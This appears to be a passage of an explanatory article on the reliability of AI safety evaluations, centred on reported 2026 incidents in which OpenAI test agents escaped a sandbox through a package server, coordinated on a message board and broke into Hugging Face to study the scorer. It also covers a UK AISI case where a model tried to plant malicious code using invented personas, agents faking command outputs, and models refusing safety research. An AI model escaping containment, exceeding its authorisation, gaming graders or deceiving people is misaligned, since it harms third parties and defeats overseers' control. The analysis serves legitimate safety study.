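Petri 2.0 uses auditor models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and averages the scores of judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If one judge scores its own family 0.3 points too favourably, the average moves by only 0.1. But if all three judges do this, Claude, GPT and Gemini models all get the same 0.1-point advantage, while a model such as Grok 4 gets none. Grok 4 scored badly for deceiving users. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them, so favouritism probably doesn't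 explain the whole result.

Panels of judges from different model families reduce favouritism more than they reduce shared blind spots. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel drawn from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. If the correlation Kohli found between judges also held for safety transcripts, Petri's three judges would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges.

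Human readers can catch both faults if they also read transcripts the judge didn't flag, since a bad transcript that the judge scores as harmless won't be among the flagged ones. If 5% of the transcripts scored as harmless are actually bad, someone who reads 60 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Outside testers reduce the developer's control over the result. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep Petri independent of any AI company. The British government's AI Security Institute tested models including an early version of Opus 4.5 for sabotage of safety research. It found none, although two Claude models often refused to do the research. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also had the impression that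 similar problems might remain undetected.

The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, praised Anthropic's openness but called for independent evaluators with real authority. Even so, an outside organisation that uses the same judge models as Anthropic will inherit their blind spots.

A test that people finish before the model exists is the simplest protection against interference, because the model can't have shaped it. If the test software later needs repairs, developers can run the old and new versions on earlier models and investigate any unexpected change in scores. This comparison would miss a change that affects only the new model, so someone would still have to read the code.

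Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. Opus 4.6 solved nearly every task in Cybench, a test of hacking skills, so Anthropic could no longer use the test to measure progress. The model had also roughly reached the thresholds on automated tests of AI research ability. To decide whether it could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on impressions of its work and a survey of 16 employees, all of whom said it could not. The survey did not depend on a model's grading, but the respondents worked for the company that was about to release the model.

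## The OpenAI models that broke out of a test to find its answers

Even when people write and grade a test without a model's help, the model may find an unintended way to score well. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a public benchmark that measures how well they can break into software. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Hundreds of agents instead got out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions or clues about the scoring.

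Most of the details come from OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), both published on 26 August. The three investigators, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they could install software from an internal package server, and they escaped through it.

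### Warnings from May to July

The trouble began during training on 8 May, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the server that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the server to get online, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity.

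On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package server. A security alert the next day led staff to the test, but they decided it did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaw that had given them control, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand that agents were working together through a message board.

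The next day, agents got online again and set up a new board.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left public, and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's systems |
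| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is responsible |
| 19 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's own systems and set off an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI takes responsibility in public |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them used the new board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

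OpenAI was slow to realise that its own models were behind the intrusion. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of the credentials after the attack. In its public statement, OpenAI (2026) promised a full review with outside advisers.

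### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face. They copied four private code repositories, read some private data, and took credentials for cloud services, the company's internal network and its messaging system. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never took effect. The agents took about 17,600 actions in total, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Hugging Face as saying that most of them failed.

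In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It was still checking whether the agents had reached data belonging to partners or customers. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards, which the attacking agents did not have, blocked the work, so the staff switched to an open model.

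The agents also took over a testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and stored files in a stranger's account on another service. The Decoder reports that they compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

The known harm is therefore mainly stolen data and credentials, and the cost of cleaning up. It could have been much worse. One agent noticed that a stolen key would let it restart or delete running Hugging Face machines. It held back because of the "huge ethical risks", in Wijk and colleagues' paraphrase, but kept using its other stolen credentials.

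### A cheat the agents did not trust

Fortune (2026) reported in July, based on OpenAI's first account, that the models had correctly guessed that Hugging Face held the solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that many agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents already had a method for working out the flag for any task, which took them no more than four hours to develop, according to Greenblatt (2026). However, they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended weakness.

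OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they had worked out and received full marks.

Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not check these classifications in detail, and the two motives overlap, so the first account was more incomplete than wrong.

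Working out the flags was evaluation gaming, because a correct flag would no longer have shown that an agent could exploit the program. If the agents had trusted this cheat, OpenAI would have got a misleading score and Hugging Face might have been left alone. But they imagined a check against it, so they searched for a more elaborate cheat, and that search caused the damage. Test designers still need checks against cheating, because without them the easy cheat works. But they should expect a persistent agent to respond to a check by looking elsewhere for a way to cheat, and limit where it can look.

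The search was also unsafe exploration. Many agents searched Hugging Face without a clear idea of what they would find, on the chance that something there would be useful. They also experimented on themselves. One agent volunteered to try an action that might reset its environment and never came back, and the others then warned against repeating the test. Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of any experiment, and no cautious fallback policy, like the one in the race car, took over before an action could harm it.

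Nobody had given the agents a choice about where to look for answers. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the intended weakness, and the network was supposed to block everything else. The agents did not follow the instructions, and the network's limits failed.

The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious.

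### Faulty tests or models ready to cheat

One explanation is that the test itself was at fault. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. An agent with several days to spend on an impossible task has plenty of time to look for a way around it.

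The benchmark may contain even more faulty tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, its creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness, which would be at least 270 tasks. If so, models must have produced correct flags for 70 or more of them in some unintended way, and ExploitGym scores already included those successes.

The other explanation is that the models were ready to cheat. OpenAI's review of past training supports this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it copy the original, and training rewarded the result. Cheating of this kind became more frequent during the training runs that led to the incident. In one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed forbidden parts of the environment and shared data they were not supposed to share.

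These explanations are connected because broken tasks and missing tools in training let the models earn rewards by breaking the rules, and ExploitGym then gave them more broken tasks. Like the later o3 checkpoints, which sided with their grader, these models were trained by a process that rewarded the score.

OpenAI also reports that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. This suggests that the right instructions can suppress the behaviour. But the agents in July already had an instruction to use only the intended weakness, so a developer can't assume that any clear rule will be enough.

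The evidence about training comes from OpenAI alone, because its agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded that question. Because the transcripts were so long, Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of them. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Their account may therefore be too favourable to the agents, as one would expect when a model judges agents related to it.

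Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that agents in its own tests had reached the systems of three organisations, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI's package server or its way of training models.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident later that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

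| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The Institute found no resulting harm. Agents in later runs found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left for them. The runs were therefore not fully independent, and the rate of 9 in 43 is only a rough guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this.

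The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so no agent broke out of the test environment here. It had also set up some tasks incorrectly, so they appeared to have no permitted solution. But these errors can't fully explain the rule-breaking, because in some runs an agent broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

Another possibility is that the agent thought the people it targeted were part of the simulation. UK AISI returned to this in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. So it doesn't seem to have attacked because it thought the target was simulated or because it didn't know the attack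 was wrong. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

Differences between models in the same situations are the clearest evidence that readiness to cheat matters. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for AI agents across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

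| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A faulty scenario could raise all these rates, but it would not by itself make one model cheat nearly 80 times as often as another. Some of the gap could come from models that detect a test and cheat less because of it. Still, developers can evidently build models that cheat far less than others under the same conditions.

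A low cheating rate is not enough when a developer runs many agents. At 0.8%, about 80 of every 10,000 runs would still involve cheating. In July, a single agent started the main message board, and more than 50 others were using it within hours. Better models are less likely to start something like this, but containment has to work even if one of them finds a way out.

### New limits at OpenAI and questions from Brussels

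OpenAI announced that it is restricting network access throughout its research systems and running risky code in isolated virtual machines, with two independent layers of network controls. It will use models to monitor the reasoning and actions of other models during training and testing. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. In the most serious cases, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In training, OpenAI plans to penalise unsafe behaviour more widely and to set thresholds at which it will intervene.

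OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But an alert on 27 June had already led staff to the right test, and they let it continue. So the new rule about pausing may matter at least as much as the new monitors.

The monitors also depend on accurate records. The agents in July wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating, but many wanted to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked command outputs in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both findings can be true if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received. Reasoning may also become less reliable evidence if models get better at hiding it from monitors.

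The UK Institute is making similar changes. Its evaluators will have to justify internet access for each test, and new monitoring will be able to block actions during a test. The Institute will also check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. This check would remove one known cause of the trouble, although it can be hard to prove that a weakness in a program can't be exploited.

Regulators have begun to respond. The Next Web (2026) reported in October that the European Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. According to Reuters (2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or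 €15 million, whichever is higher.

The law may not cover such tests, as some lawyers argue that its research exemption applies to them. The exemption could be decisive for OpenAI because the model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.
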